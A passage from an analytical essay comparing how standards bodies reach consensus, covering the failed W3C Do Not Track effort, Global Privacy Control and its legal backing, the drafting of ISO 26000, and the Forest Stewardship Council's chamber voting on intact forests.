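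The advertisers had offered more earlier. In February 2012 the DAA promised to make the browser signal work as an opt-out within nine months. Advertisers would lose little by this as long as few people used the signal, and by April 2013 fewer than 2 million Americans had used the DAA's own opt-out. Then Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The working group agreed in June 2012 that browsers should not do this, but Microsoft went ahead in August. In July 2013 the general counsel of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a DAA member, told the group that 20 to 25 per cent of his members' users were sending the signal and that he expected about half to do so soon. He said that treating it as an opt-out was "no longer tenable".

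The blocs in the worked example had fixed limits, but the advertisers' limit moved because the cost of the duty depended on how many people invoked it. All the participants Tene and Hughes interviewed, including campaigners, called Microsoft's decision a disaster for the talks.

### How the chairs controlled the text

W3C works by consensus, and its chairs decide when a group has reached it. Mayer recalled that the chairs at first wanted agreement from three blocs: tracking companies, browser makers and user advocates. He also said that the rules changed depending on when he asked and whom. For the first year and a half the chairs mostly moderated, and the working draft listed rival options side by side. Members could freely reopen old questions, and the group's list of issues passed 240.

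Peter Swire, a law professor who became co-chair in November 2012, tried to force a conclusion. In June 2013 he issued a draft with a single option on each point and asked for amendments. The DAA and its allies proposed what amounted to a replacement. The chairs then asked members for objections to either text by 12 July and announced on 15 July that the group had rejected the DAA's version.

No one had counted votes. When an advertising consultant asked how this could be a group decision, Roessler (2013), a W3C staff member, answered that the chairs had picked the option with the weakest objections. Under W3C's rules, groups should favor such a text even over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. This protects a minority with good arguments from a coalition that has brought more people. But someone has to judge which objections are weak, and here the judges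 included the man who had issued one of the two drafts.

The chairs also supplied the criteria for judging proposals. In February 2013 Swire had proposed five criteria for a successful standard, including that it should significantly change existing practice. The group never formally adopted them, although few members objected. The July decision treated them as important measures, and a proposal that let companies keep targeting people who had sent the signal was bound to do badly on changing existing practice.

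Fielding (2013), an Adobe engineer and an editor of the technical specification, preferred the June draft and accepted the result as a choice between two complete texts. But he complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the DAA's proposal and not those to their own draft, whose definition of tracking he considered new and far too broad. He wrote that he had proposed at least five definitions, and that the chairs had consistently kept the group from discussing the question. With only two texts to choose from, the group could no longer adopt a middle definition like the one nobody had opposed at Princeton.

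### Withdrawals and a poll

The group missed its deadline at the end of July 2013. Mayer left soon afterwards and wrote, "This is not process: This is the absence of process." Swire left in August to join a White House review of intelligence agencies. In September the DAA withdrew and announced its own forum. Swire replied that he no longer saw a path to a standard with active support from both sides, according to Pfeifle, who covered the talks for a privacy trade publication.

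W3C polled the remaining members on what to do next. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Future of W3C Do-Not-Track in doubt*, the poll ran from 18 September to 9 October, and 43 people answered while 66 did not. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End* reports that 20 backed disbanding the group and 22 opposed it. Advertising associations and privacy campaigners, some of them each other's fiercest opponents, both favoured disbanding. Microsoft and W3C's chief executive wanted to continue. The chairs' existing plan had 16 supporters and 26 opponents. The most popular option, with 21 in favour and 15 against, was to finish the signal first and deal with compliance later.

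A two-vote margin among fewer than half the members, some of whom belonged to the same organisation, is weak evidence of what the group wanted. The result was also not binding, because the decision was up to W3C's director. Cargill (2013), by then one of three chairs, circulated an agenda for discussing the results. Its stated assumptions were that the charter would not change and that the group would continue. An advertising lawyer asked why the poll had then offered members the options of changing the charter and ending the work. Cargill denied that the chairs had decided in advance.

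The chairs did take up Fielding's point. By late October they were drawing up a shortlist of definitions of tracking, although Brookman (2013), another chair, had earlier argued that the group didn't need to define the term. Members kept leaving, however. The Network Advertising Initiative, a trade body, was one of them, and its withdrawal notice, *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process*, says that the group had shrunk from nearly 70 organisations and experts to about a dozen individuals.

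### A strict text that bound nobody

Those who stayed produced two documents. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) defines the signal and bars browsers from sending it unless the user has chosen to, which had been the advertisers' main demand. The rules on how a website should treat the user's data are in a separate document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which defines tracking as collecting data about a user's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from.

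A third party that receives the signal must not link a user's activity across contexts or attach an identifier to the user's browser. The exceptions are consent, data that can no longer identify anyone, and use for billing, security, debugging or limiting how often a person sees an advertisement. A company that disregards the signal must say so and list its reasons in its privacy policy.

This is narrower than the June 2013 draft, whose definition did not require activity on more than one site. But it is much stricter than the DAA's proposal, because it prohibits scores linked to a user's browser and omits the market research exception that the DAA wanted. The chairs refused to weaken the text enough for everyone to accept it, and the firms it was meant to restrain left.

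Nothing obliged those firms to return. The text describes practices "to which a server may claim adherence", so a company has duties under it only if it claims to follow it. American law makes it safer not to make that claim. Tene and Hughes explain that the FTC can act against a company that publicly commits to a code and breaks it, so an advertising network that adopted the standard would have risked enforcement, while one that ignored it would not. Jia (2019) announced for W3C that the group had closed on 17 January 2019 because adoption had not proceeded.

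An earlier W3C project had already shown that a voluntary privacy standard can achieve little even when software supports it. In 2002 W3C published P3P, a format for websites to describe their privacy practices so that browsers could check them automatically. Internet Explorer, the only major browser to adopt it, blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable policy, and thousands of sites got round this by posting bogus policies.

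### What each side could live without

Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, told Tene and Hughes that advertisers would do best if the talks produced no result, because companies could track people for as long as the talks continued, whereas the campaigners needed a clear win. His account is mostly right, but it omits that the companies were also competing with one another. Some told the interviewers that they worried more about rivals gaining an advantage through the standard than about the campaigners. It also omits that the campaigners could lose from a deal. After a meeting in May 2013, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that a weak standard would be worse than none, because it would give users a false sense of privacy and let advertisers tell legislators that they had solved the problem.

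So the campaigners had a minimum they would accept, just as the advertisers had a maximum. If campaigners reject anything below 6 on a ten-point scale of strictness and advertisers reject anything above 3, no text can satisfy both, however many people take part or however well the chair performs. Only a change in what happens without a deal can close the gap. The FTC's leaders had hinted at regulation, and a Senate bill would have ordered the agency to write rules, but the bill had not moved since the spring of 2013, so the advertisers had little reason to make concessions to avoid it.

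The parties moved towards compromise when their alternatives to a deal got worse. Mayer recalled that campaigners made concessions after Microsoft's default threatened to end the talks, and that advertisers hinted at some when browser makers seemed ready to block tracking in their software. This is one participant's memory, but it fits the idea that what the parties faced without a deal influenced them more than the meetings did.

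### What slows a standards committee

Engineers had run consensus processes for decades before Do Not Track, most famously at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards. Anyone can join an IETF working group, and the group takes no formal votes. A chair judges whether it has reached "rough consensus", meaning it has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still hold them. Companies then decide whether to build the result. The method works well when everyone gains from compatibility and few care which version is chosen. The process slowed in the 1990s as the internet became commercial.

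Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, linked the 1993–2003 slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from a standard. To separate those conflicts from other causes of delay, such as more participants, harder technology or overworked editors, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes. Some become standards, so a firm with a product to sell has a reason to fight over them. Others only describe ideas, without a formal endorsement, and give firms much less to fight about. Both go through the same publication process, often in the same committee, so any extra time that standards take is probably due to conflict.

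Drafts of the study measured commercial interest by the share of participants from the private sector, which Simcoe called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard needed in one draft, and five to eight days in another. The private-sector share rose by 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about seven extra months for a typical standard. The effect was larger in committees whose standards were more likely to connect with proprietary technology, as one would expect if commercial interests caused the delay.

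This is fairly good evidence that conflict, and not size alone, explains the extra delay, since a committee that is slow only because of its size should be slow with both kinds of document. The design is less useful for judging whether size makes conflict worse, since each new company may bring another product to defend. Companies also chose their committees, and presumably joined those where they expected conflict. Longer delays were also associated with more citations later, so some of the time went to more important standards.

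Do Not Track resembles an extreme form of the contested kind of document. When an IETF committee argues over two workable designs, even the losing firms usually need a common standard, but many advertisers did not need one at all. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, describe this kind of bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. They find that a neutral party who breaks the deadlock can improve on the waiting, even without knowing which proposal is better. Swire tried to do that in July 2013, but the advertisers did not regard him as neutral and could walk away from his decision without losing anything.

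### Global Privacy Control

In October 2020 a small coalition published a new signal, Global Privacy Control. Its few editors came from organisations including *The New York Times*, the browser company Brave, the search company DuckDuckGo and Wesleyan University. Technically it is almost the same as Do Not Track, since both add a line to each request a browser sends.

Unlike Do Not Track, Global Privacy Control has the support of law. The California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in January 2020, lets the state's residents tell companies to stop selling their personal data. Regulations that the state's attorney general completed in August 2020 required companies to treat a browser signal as a valid request. Its drafters therefore did not have to persuade advertisers to honour the signal or agree with them on what tracking meant. The legislature had already defined a sale, and a ballot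 measure in November 2020 extended the right to cover data shared for advertising across different sites. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states now also require companies to honour such signals.

California has two enforcers, the attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency. Consumers can complain to either but cannot sue over an ignored signal. Four cases about failures to honour opt-outs had brought in $6.85 million by February 2026.

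| Date | Company | Enforcer | Sum | Main allegation about opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | Attorney general | $1.2 million | Ignored the signal, and did not disclose that it sold data |
| July 2025 | Healthline | Attorney general | $1.55 million | Kept sharing readers' data with advertisers after they opted out |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | Privacy agency | $1.35 million | Failed to honour opt-out signals, among other breaches |
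| February 2026 | Disney | Attorney general | $2.75 million | Applied the signal to one device only, even when the user had logged in |

These are small sums for companies of this size, and the attorney general's cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations. The cases still show that an outsider can establish a breach. An investigator can switch the signal on, visit a site and record whether it keeps sending data to advertisers. In September 2025 California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint sweep of companies that appeared to ignore the signal. California has also passed a law requiring browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027. W3C could only ask browser makers to follow its rules on defaults, and Microsoft did not follow them.

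### What explains the difference

Too much else changed between 2011 and 2020 to attribute the different outcomes to the second group being smaller. The EU's data protection law had taken effect, and Safari and Firefox had begun to block many tracking cookies by default, so honouring a signal cost advertisers less than it would have in 2012. Some of the industry had also changed sides, and a large publisher helped write the new specification.

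The new signal is also less demanding in one respect. A company that receives it must stop selling or sharing the user's data, but can still collect a good deal for its own purposes. Under the W3C text, a third party must not collect most data that would link a user's activity across sites. The weaker requirement may partly explain the difference in outcome.

The law seems to have mattered most. One small group drafted Global Privacy Control, and the signal means the same thing technically wherever a user lives, but it creates no duty in a state without a law that recognises it. California's weaker law on Do Not Track did not lead to wide adoption. Since 2014 the law has required websites to disclose how they respond to that signal, but a site can comply by stating that it does nothing.

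The small group did not do all the drafting, and it avoided the hardest argument because others had already had it. California's legislature passed its privacy act on 28 June 2018, hours before the deadline for withdrawing a stricter ballot measure that would otherwise have gone to the voters. Companies that disliked the bill had reason to prefer it to the ballot measure, which the legislature would have found harder to amend. The attorney general then took public comments on the regulations. Hundreds of people and firms took part in making the rule, but none could block it by refusing to agree, and advertisers could not avoid it by withdrawing from the process.

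Legislators could have attached a similar duty to Do Not Track. The signal was simple, browsers already sent it, and W3C's final definition was precise enough for a regulator to apply. In 2023 a regional court in Berlin went some way towards this in a consumer federation's case against LinkedIn. The company had told users that it did not respond to Do Not Track, and the court found this misleading because EU law lets people object by automated means to the use of their data. W3C had abandoned the standard four years earlier.

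## ISO 26000: a very large working group and a standard without certification

W3C's tracking standard binds only companies that choose to claim they follow it. ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, has even less force. A much larger group wrote it between 2005 and 2010. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies best known for technical standards. The guide's 106 pages cover human rights, labour, the environment, corruption and consumer protection, and ISO forbids anyone to certify a company against it. ISO ruled out certification before the group first met, so the lack of certification is not evidence that several hundred people could not agree on anything stricter.

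### The mandate

In 2002 ISO's Technical Management Board, which supervises its standards work, set up an advisory group on corporate social responsibility. The 24 members came from standards bodies, industry, universities, trade unions and two non-governmental organisations, among others. In April 2004 they advised ISO to write guidance rather than a specification "against which conformity can be assessed". The representative of WWF, the conservation group, filed a minority report asking for more on the environment and public reporting, but agreed that ISO should write guidance.

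The board turned the advice into a mandate. ISO's *New work item proposal* (2004), sent to the national bodies that October, states that the document "shall not be intended for third-party certification". It also requires the verb "should" throughout and suggests a sentence to exclude regulatory and contractual use. That ruled out contracts, certification and statutes, three of the usual ways to give a text force. The national bodies approved the proposal, and ISO (2005) scheduled the drafting group's first meeting for 7 March 2005.

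The size of the drafting group therefore did not cause the lack of certification. Its expected breadth may have contributed, because the advisory group thought commitments in so complex a field could not be harmonised, and people who expect disagreement may choose a weak instrument in advance. But the advisers' other main reason would apply to a committee of any size. They thought ISO had no authority to set social obligations, which governments and intergovernmental bodies should define.

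Ward (2011), in *The ISO 26000 International Guidance Standard on Social Responsibility*, reports that many industry commentators feared NGOs would use a corporate standard against companies. The advisory group responded by extending the subject to organisations of every kind. Ward took part in the drafting from 2005 on behalf of an environment and development institute, and does not claim to be neutral.

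The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which governments, employers and unions jointly set labour standards, wanted to protect its own role, so it signed an agreement with ISO before the drafting group met. The agreement required the guidance to be fully consistent with ILO standards and gave the ILO a right to take part at every level. The drafting group had no say in this, but in this case the advance decision protected the strength of the text, because the participants could not compromise on labour provisions weaker than the ILO's.

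### Who took part

ISO (2010) counted 436 experts and 195 observers in the working group in February 2010, from 94 countries and 42 international organisations. By May the participants came from 99 countries, and ISO now puts the number of experts at about 500. Fewer people attended any one meeting, with just over 200 at the first and 470, including observers, at the last, in Copenhagen in May 2010.

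Each national standards body could nominate up to six experts, ideally one from each of six categories: industry, government, labour, consumers, NGOs, and a mixed group of academics, consultants and others. International organisations could send two each. The standards bodies of Brazil and Sweden jointly led the group, because ISO wanted to pair a developing country with a developed one. Formally, the experts spoke for themselves, not for their countries.

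Only 26 of the 80 national delegations listed in *Can ISO, in its current form, be an organization for societal standards?* (Guertler and Schneider, 2009) had members from all six stakeholder categories in November 2009. Labour was missing from 42, consumers from 31 and industry from 19. Guertler and Schneider came from the business side and doubted that ISO should write such standards, but their list names each country, so others could check it. The ILO's *Statement of the International Labour Office on ISO/TS/P 289* (2020) says that some national bodies let each category elect its representative, while others assigned people to categories whether or not they represented them. It calls the six-category design a "half measure" because the national bodies kept control.

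Large campaign groups were also scarce. According to a 2010 Institute for Human Rights and Business article by an NGO participant, most large international NGOs were wary from the start, and WWF and Amnesty International's British section both joined at some stage and then withdrew.

### How several hundred people drafted a text

Ward calls the first meeting chaotic. The group had trouble agreeing on basic procedure and did not settle an outline until the second meeting. In November 2007 it handed the text to a drafting task force of 24, which included one expert from a developed country and one from a developing country for each stakeholder category. From then on, the task force decided much of what the full group discussed. Before the September 2008 meeting, for example, it picked five topics for debate from about 5,200 comments on one draft, according to ISO. Over eight meetings the group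 dealt with more than 25,000 comments (ISO 2010).

Smaller groups worked on the hardest points and brought proposals back to the full meeting. Their members often defended the compromises there, even against people from their own side, which helped the hundreds of participants reach consensus. The leadership judged when they had reached it.

The working group had no authority over how ISO sold the standard. Many participants wanted ISO to give the text away, but ISO depends on income from selling standards and refused. It now charges 227 Swiss francs for a copy.

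### What "should" means in practice

One of the firmest sentences in ISO 26000 states that an organisation "should accept that respect for the rule of law is mandatory". The wording is weaker where national law conflicts with international norms: an organisation "should strive to respect such norms to the greatest extent possible". If the consequences are serious, it should review its activities in the country "as feasible and appropriate" and "consider" legitimate ways to influence the authorities.

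ISO 26000 has a very wide scope, but it prescribes little and sets no level of performance. An outsider would struggle to prove that a company had failed to strive for a goal or to consider an issue. ISO's *Guidance on social responsibility* (2010), the catalogue entry for the standard, states that it "does not contain requirements", so even an honest audit could not demonstrate conformity.

### Where breadth did weaken the text

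Drafting weakened the text somewhat, most clearly on discrimination. The draft put to a vote in early 2010 named sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. Many national delegations objected in identical words that this conflicted with religion, national laws and local culture. The Copenhagen meeting replaced "sexual orientation" with "personal relationships", a much vaguer term. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all voted against the draft and then for the final text.

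China gained less. Its delegation wanted a principle of "respect for difference" that would take precedence over international norms. The group refused, but added a sentence advising organisations to consider legal, cultural and political diversity "while being consistent with international norms of behaviour". China then voted yes, though IHRB reports that it had pressed other countries to vote no. Despite resistance from American, Canadian and Chinese participants, the group also used treaties and customary international law as the basis for its principle on international norms. This kept the principle fairly strong, though a reader without legal training cannot work out which norms it covers.

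The longest dispute was over trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally base their product regulations on any relevant international standard. A regulation that follows one is also presumed not to be an unnecessary barrier to trade. The United States and Canada worried that other countries could use ISO 26000 to defend restrictions on genetically modified products, for example. India and China worried that richer countries would use it to shut out their exports. Austria and Sweden at first opposed any clause on the subject, partly because it might weaken the standard and partly because they were content for governments to draw on the standard.

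By the end of the 2009 meeting in Quebec, Ward writes, consensus was impossible without a clause limiting the standard's legal effect. The published text therefore states that it is not an "international standard" for WTO purposes and should not be used as a basis for legal claims in any proceeding, or as evidence of how customary international law is developing. The mandate had already suggested excluding regulatory use, but these broader disclaimers emerged during drafting. A handful of governments insisted on them because the subject touched their trade interests, and the need for consensus gave them leverage over the text. They would presumably have done the same in a committee of forty.

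### The vote

National standards bodies, not the experts, decided whether to adopt the standard. Each body had one vote, and the international organisations, including those for unions and consumers, had none. Approval required support from two-thirds of the bodies that had taken part in the drafting, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast could be against.

The February 2010 draft passed narrowly, with 18 of 78 votes (23 per cent) against. Two more votes against would have forced another draft. In September, after the Copenhagen compromises, 93 per cent of the 77 votes counted were in favour. The United States, Cuba, India, Turkey and Luxembourg voted against. India had complained to ISO's board that the chair had refused to discuss deleting an annex that lists other voluntary initiatives.

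Just over a quarter of the votes could therefore block the text, however many experts supported it. This made governments that influenced their national bodies more powerful than any of the six stakeholder categories.

### Since 2010

ISO has held to the ban on certification. In November 2010 the International Accreditation Forum, which brings together the bodies that approve certifiers, resolved with ISO that there would be no accredited certification to the standard, according to Thomasnet's *Social responsibility guidance cannot be used as certification standard*. Some organisations claimed to be "certified" anyway. The text of ISO 26000 expressly allows national standards that are more demanding or of a different type. The Dutch standards body wrote recommendations for organisations that want to declare their own compliance. In 2017 ISO published an agreement, IWA 26, on using the guidance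 inside management systems. Auditors certify some of these systems, such as those based on ISO 14001, so a company can hold a certificate for a system that draws on ISO 26000, but not for ISO 26000 itself.

ISO has also published guidance on using ISO 26000 in the food chain, but a more ambitious plan to build on the standard failed. In April 2020 the French standards body, AFNOR, proposed a permanent committee to revise ISO 26000 and write a series of related standards. Its *Proposal for a new field of technical activity* (2020) warns that ISO would otherwise lose credibility to newer tools from other organisations. *第８１回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* (Saruhashi, 2021), a report by the Japanese member of ISO's board on its June 2021 meeting, records that national bodies voted 38 to 14 in favour, with 16 abstentions. The board still declined to create the committee. ISO explained that a task force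 had found risks it could not reduce for the time being, and left open a later revision.

Unions and employers had campaigned together against the French plan. The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which opposed certification, told its members that a revision "could trigger calls for it to be certifiable". Thorns, in *The ISO initiative on social responsibility will harm not help*, gives the reasons that employers shared with the unions and the ILO: new ISO texts could diverge from agreed labour standards, and would put social rules in private hands and behind a paywall. The ILO also argued that reopening the text would endanger the consensus that hundreds of people had reached. ISO had disbanded their working group when it published the standard, and its ordinary committee rules would have given the outside organisations no vote on a revision.

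The 2010 edition is still current. ISO's members confirmed it again in March 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS). It is also a European standard, and Intertek Inform lists identical Irish, Dutch, British and Swedish versions.

### Did breadth buy acceptance?

Defenders of ISO 26000 argue that its breadth won support that a stricter text would have lost. The votes support this. The guidance came within two votes of failing in February 2010, so a certifiable standard with the same contents would almost certainly have failed with the same voters. The six Gulf states changed sides after the drafters softened one clause, and consensus also required the WTO disclaimers. IHRB expected the guide to become the main reference on social responsibility outside the West, where companies had fewer standards to choose from.

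Two years after ISO 26000 was published, ISO reported that at least 60 countries had adopted it and that it was available in 22 languages. But a national standards body adopts a standard by publishing it as its own, which doesn't oblige any company to follow it. ISO also named sixteen organisations that had used the guide, including Maersk, Toyota and Petrobras. At the same event, an adviser to the International Trade Union Confederation called it the "most comprehensive and concise guidance" on what organisations should do. Human rights groups that opposed the French plan called the guide one of the most widely used standards of its kind, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B&HR organisations express concern ISO 26000 reopening could undermine mandatory due diligence*. Their praise carries some weight because they were trying to stop ISO from expanding its work in the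 field, but they were also using it to argue that the text should be left alone.

There is much less evidence that the guide changed what companies do. A Swedish housing cooperative told ISO's 2012 forum that it had trained all its staff on human rights, and that talking to local people had helped it finish projects faster. A Brazilian paper company credited the guide with helping it listen to the communities around a new mill. These are companies' own accounts, given at an event that ISO organised, and nobody compared these companies with similar ones that had not used the guide. An Indian professor at the same forum likened most companies' social responsibility reports to "bridal make-up". Because the guide contains no requirements, an auditor cannot say how many users fall short of it.

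The same human rights groups feared that reopening ISO 26000 would distract legislators from laws requiring companies to check their operations and suppliers for abuses. By 2020, ten years after the guide appeared, they were looking to those laws for enforceable duties.

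## The Forest Stewardship Council: equal votes for three groups of members

ISO 26000 contains no requirements that an auditor can check. Environmental groups founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) so that outside auditors would check how companies manage forests, and companies that passed could label their wood and paper. After governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, the groups turned to buyers instead, as *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007) describes. FSC has over 1,200 members in more than 90 countries, and its certificates cover 171.4 million hectares of forest, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

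FSC's members approve worldwide principles and criteria. FSC turns these into generic indicators, which are statements specific enough for an auditor to check. A group in each country adapts the indicators into a national standard. A forest manager who wants a certificate hires a certification body, a private company that audits the forest against that standard every year. Firms that process or trade the wood need a separate certificate, so that a label in a shop refers back to a certified forest.

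### How members vote

Members join an environmental, a social or an economic chamber. The economic chamber, which includes the timber companies, has the most members, but each chamber holds a third of the votes regardless of size, as FSC explains to applicants. Each chamber splits its votes equally between members from richer countries (the North) and poorer ones (the South). Within each half, organisations hold 90 per cent of the votes and individuals 10 per cent.

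A motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of all votes cast. Members with more than half of each chamber's voting power must take part, and abstentions count only towards this quorum. FSC (2025) treats a vote that meets these tests as consensus in its rules for the 2025 General Assembly. FSC establishes consensus by counting votes, whereas the chairs of the Do Not Track group had to judge whose objections were weak.

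| Environmental chamber in favour | Social chamber in favour | Economic chamber in favour | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 49% | 83% | Fails in the economic chamber |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails to reach two-thirds |
| 60% | 75% | 75% | 70% | Passes |

Suppose everyone votes, and every environmental and social member supports a stricter logging rule. Northern companies hold 45 per cent of the economic chamber's votes. If they all vote no, they need only another five points to deny the rule a majority in that chamber, which is a ninth of the southern companies' votes. The rule then fails with five-sixths of the total vote in favour.

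A 2022 motion on incentives for conserving intact forest failed because the economic chamber did not support it, although the environmental and social chambers did. In *Intact Forest Landscapes*, a discussion paper written for FSC, Davies (2025) suggests that this was because the motion mainly aimed to support Indigenous peoples and local communities, and because its backers expected companies that sell FSC products to pay into a fund. Opposition from only part of a chamber usually fails to block a motion. In 2012, 40 per cent of the environmental chamber voted against new principles and criteria, which passed anyway, according to *2014 Quarterly Progress Reports (Q2)* (2014), a Greenpeace chronology. With 60 per cent support in that chamber, the text needed an average of only 70 per cent in the other two.

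The three chambers do not have equal influence over the agenda. Before the 2025 Assembly, members ranked the policy motions in a survey that counted every member equally, which gives the largest chamber the most influence over the order. The order matters because FSC drops any motion the Assembly does not reach. Of the 49 motions that members had debated by the time they met in Panama City in October 2025, 36 came to a vote and 16 passed. One that never came to a vote would have improved the handling of complaints against companies associated with FSC (FSC, *Motions Outcomes*, 2025). Members had also proposed a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and a change in the weight of individual votes, but neither is on FSC's published list of successful motions (FSC, 2025).

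### Motion 65: a vote to protect intact forests

An intact forest landscape is an unbroken natural area of at least 50,000 hectares, mostly forest, with no sign of significant human activity. In 2014 Greenpeace International proposed that FSC protect these landscapes inside certified forests. A company from the southern half of the economic chamber and a Danish conservation group seconded the motion. Nearly 500 people attended the Assembly that passed it, according to FSC Canada (2014).

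FSC's *High Conservation Value 2 (HCV2)* (2014), the text of Motion 65, required national groups to write indicators that would protect "the vast majorities" of intact landscapes. If a country had no standard with these indicators by the end of 2016, each certified company there would have to protect a core of at least 80 per cent of the intact landscape within its forest. Because of this strict default, a national group could not spare its loggers by failing to agree on a standard.

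The fallback took effect in January 2017 under FSC's *Advice Note for the interpretation of the default clause of Motion 65* (2016). Companies got no transition period, which FSC's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Advice Note for the Motion 65* (2019) defends partly by noting that members had adopted the motion in 2014. Logging and road building could affect at most 20 per cent of the intact landscape in a company's forest, and could not shrink any such landscape below 50,000 hectares. In 2018, new generic indicators made protecting 80 per cent the default for national standards too. Inside the protected core, industrial activity could affect no more than 0.5 per cent of the area in a year and 5 per cent in total, and only if it brought clear conservation and social benefits.

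Under FSC's statutes, neither the Board nor the staff can modify a motion after it passes; only another Assembly vote can, as FSC (2022) confirmed in a paper on Motion 65. But Motion 65 did not define "vast majorities", and it applied the 80 per cent figure only where no national standard existed. In 2019 the Board approved guidance that let national groups choose a lower figure, still above 50 per cent, if there was evidence that 80 per cent was not the best for conservation. Guidance published in 2020 interpreted "vast majority" as more than half.

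In a concession (an area that a government leases to a logging company) with 100,000 hectares of intact forest, an 80 per cent rule leaves 20,000 hectares open to logging, and a 50 per cent rule leaves 50,000. In July 2025, Davies checked the standards for 44 countries with intact landscapes.

| Share of the intact landscape that the national standard protects | Countries |
|---|---|
| All of it, or no industrial activity allowed | 2 (Norway and Finland) |
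| 80% | 19 |
| 70% | 1 (Guyana) |
| 50% or 51% | 10 |
| 80%, or 50% under certain conditions | 2 (Brazil and Peru) |
| 30%, 50% or 80%, depending on conditions | 1 (Russia) |
| No percentage | 9 |

Six of the nine standards without a percentage were older than the 2018 indicators. Eleven years after the vote, fewer than half of the countries had a firm 80 per cent rule or a stricter one.

### From fixed percentages to monitoring

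Opponents of the rule argued that it would drive companies out of the system. In 2017 members voted for regional studies of its effects. The studies found that certified forests contained only a small share of the intact forest: 0.6 per cent in Brazil, 1.4 per cent in the Congo Basin, 2.3 per cent in Russia and 7 per cent in Canada. Loggers also risked breaching government contracts that set their harvest levels. According to FSC's 2022 paper, the label has proven value for pulp and paper but not yet for solid wood, which meant that many tropical loggers had less to lose by leaving.

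In 2022 members passed Motion 23, which called for protection across whole landscapes and a temporary rule in the meantime. The temporary rule let some certified companies in Latin America and Central Africa affect up to half of the intact landscape in their forests if they had run out of other places to log. FSC first set the rule to expire at the end of 2024 and later extended it to June 2026. Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of the Congo ran pilots to write new indicators.

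Stricter enforcement then caused a crisis. Assurance Services International, which oversees the certification bodies for FSC, began citing them for major breaches because they had not dealt with companies whose harvest plans did not account for the rules on intact forest. FSC's local staff estimated that Brazil could lose 1.5 to 2.5 million of its 9.5 million certified hectares, and the Republic of the Congo nearly all of its 3 million. Although inspectors were enforcing the rules, the Board granted two temporary exemptions in the pilot countries in March 2025 because companies could leave the scheme.

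Motion 45, which passed in October 2025, replaces the fixed percentages. Joeri Zwerts, an ecologist and individual member of the environmental chamber, proposed it, and members of the other two chambers seconded it. Under FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025), companies can log in intact landscapes if they maintain the forest's ecological integrity and its social and cultural values. They must monitor wildlife and habitat, for example by comparing logged and unlogged areas before and after the work. The motion's rationale is that if certified companies leave, others will log the same forests under weaker standards.

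WWF and ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association, supported the motion. ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025) reports that an overwhelming majority voted for it. According to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, Zwerts had spent six months revising the text with Indigenous peoples, unions, governments and others. Some environmental members still told Davies that FSC had never implemented Motion 65 as its supporters intended.

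Under the motion, the change has "immediate effect", but FSC is phasing it in over several years. The Board started the work in December 2025, and a technical group of six people drafted the first requirements, with Zwerts as an outside expert. One of the six came from ATIBT and one from a certification body. The result is a twelve-clause advice note for the four pilot countries. According to FSC, the clauses on identifying and planning for intact landscapes took effect on 1 July 2026, and those on management and monitoring will follow in January 2027. ATIBT's *IFL* (2026) reports that revised national standards are in force in Canada, Peru and the Republic of the Congo, while Brazil's was still awaiting approval in July.

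Other tropical countries keep their existing percentages for now. In April, *Advice Notes on Intact Forest Landscapes* (Muir, Trolliet and Cornejo, 2026) presented a proposal to let companies there protect only 30 per cent if they also accept the new monitoring duties. FSC does not expect to write the whole approach into national standards until after January 2029, more than fourteen years after the original vote.

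The chamber rule at first protected Motion 65, because opponents could not repeal the motion without a majority of the environmental chamber. Most of the weakening before 2025 came through guidance, temporary rules and exemptions. Motion 45 may turn out better for wildlife, since protecting 80 per cent of a very small certified area does little. But an auditor could check the old 80 per cent rule against a satellite map. The draft clauses that Muir and colleagues presented require the important features of a landscape to be able to recover to a level similar to their undisturbed state, and an auditor needs years of data and considerable judgement to find a breach of that requirement.

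### More detailed rules and stricter rules

American timber companies responded to FSC with their own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), founded by their national trade association. According to *What Is the Evidence for Changes in Eco-Labeling Requirements?* (Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore, 2015), earlier theory had predicted that the two programmes would become more alike but never the same. The same researchers tested this in *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'* by comparing the programmes' American standards on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016.

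They found that both programmes covered a similar range of issues throughout, and that this range changed little, although both began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010. Both became more prescriptive, FSC by a larger margin, which widened the gap between them. The researchers could not combine performance levels into a single score, because most allow only a qualitative comparison. On individual issues, FSC's requirements were often much more demanding. For example, FSC barred companies from converting forest to other uses except in limited areas with clear conservation benefits, while SFI had no specific policy on conversion. FSC normally required companies to map old-growth forest as conservation forest, while SFI asked them to support old-growth conservation programmes.

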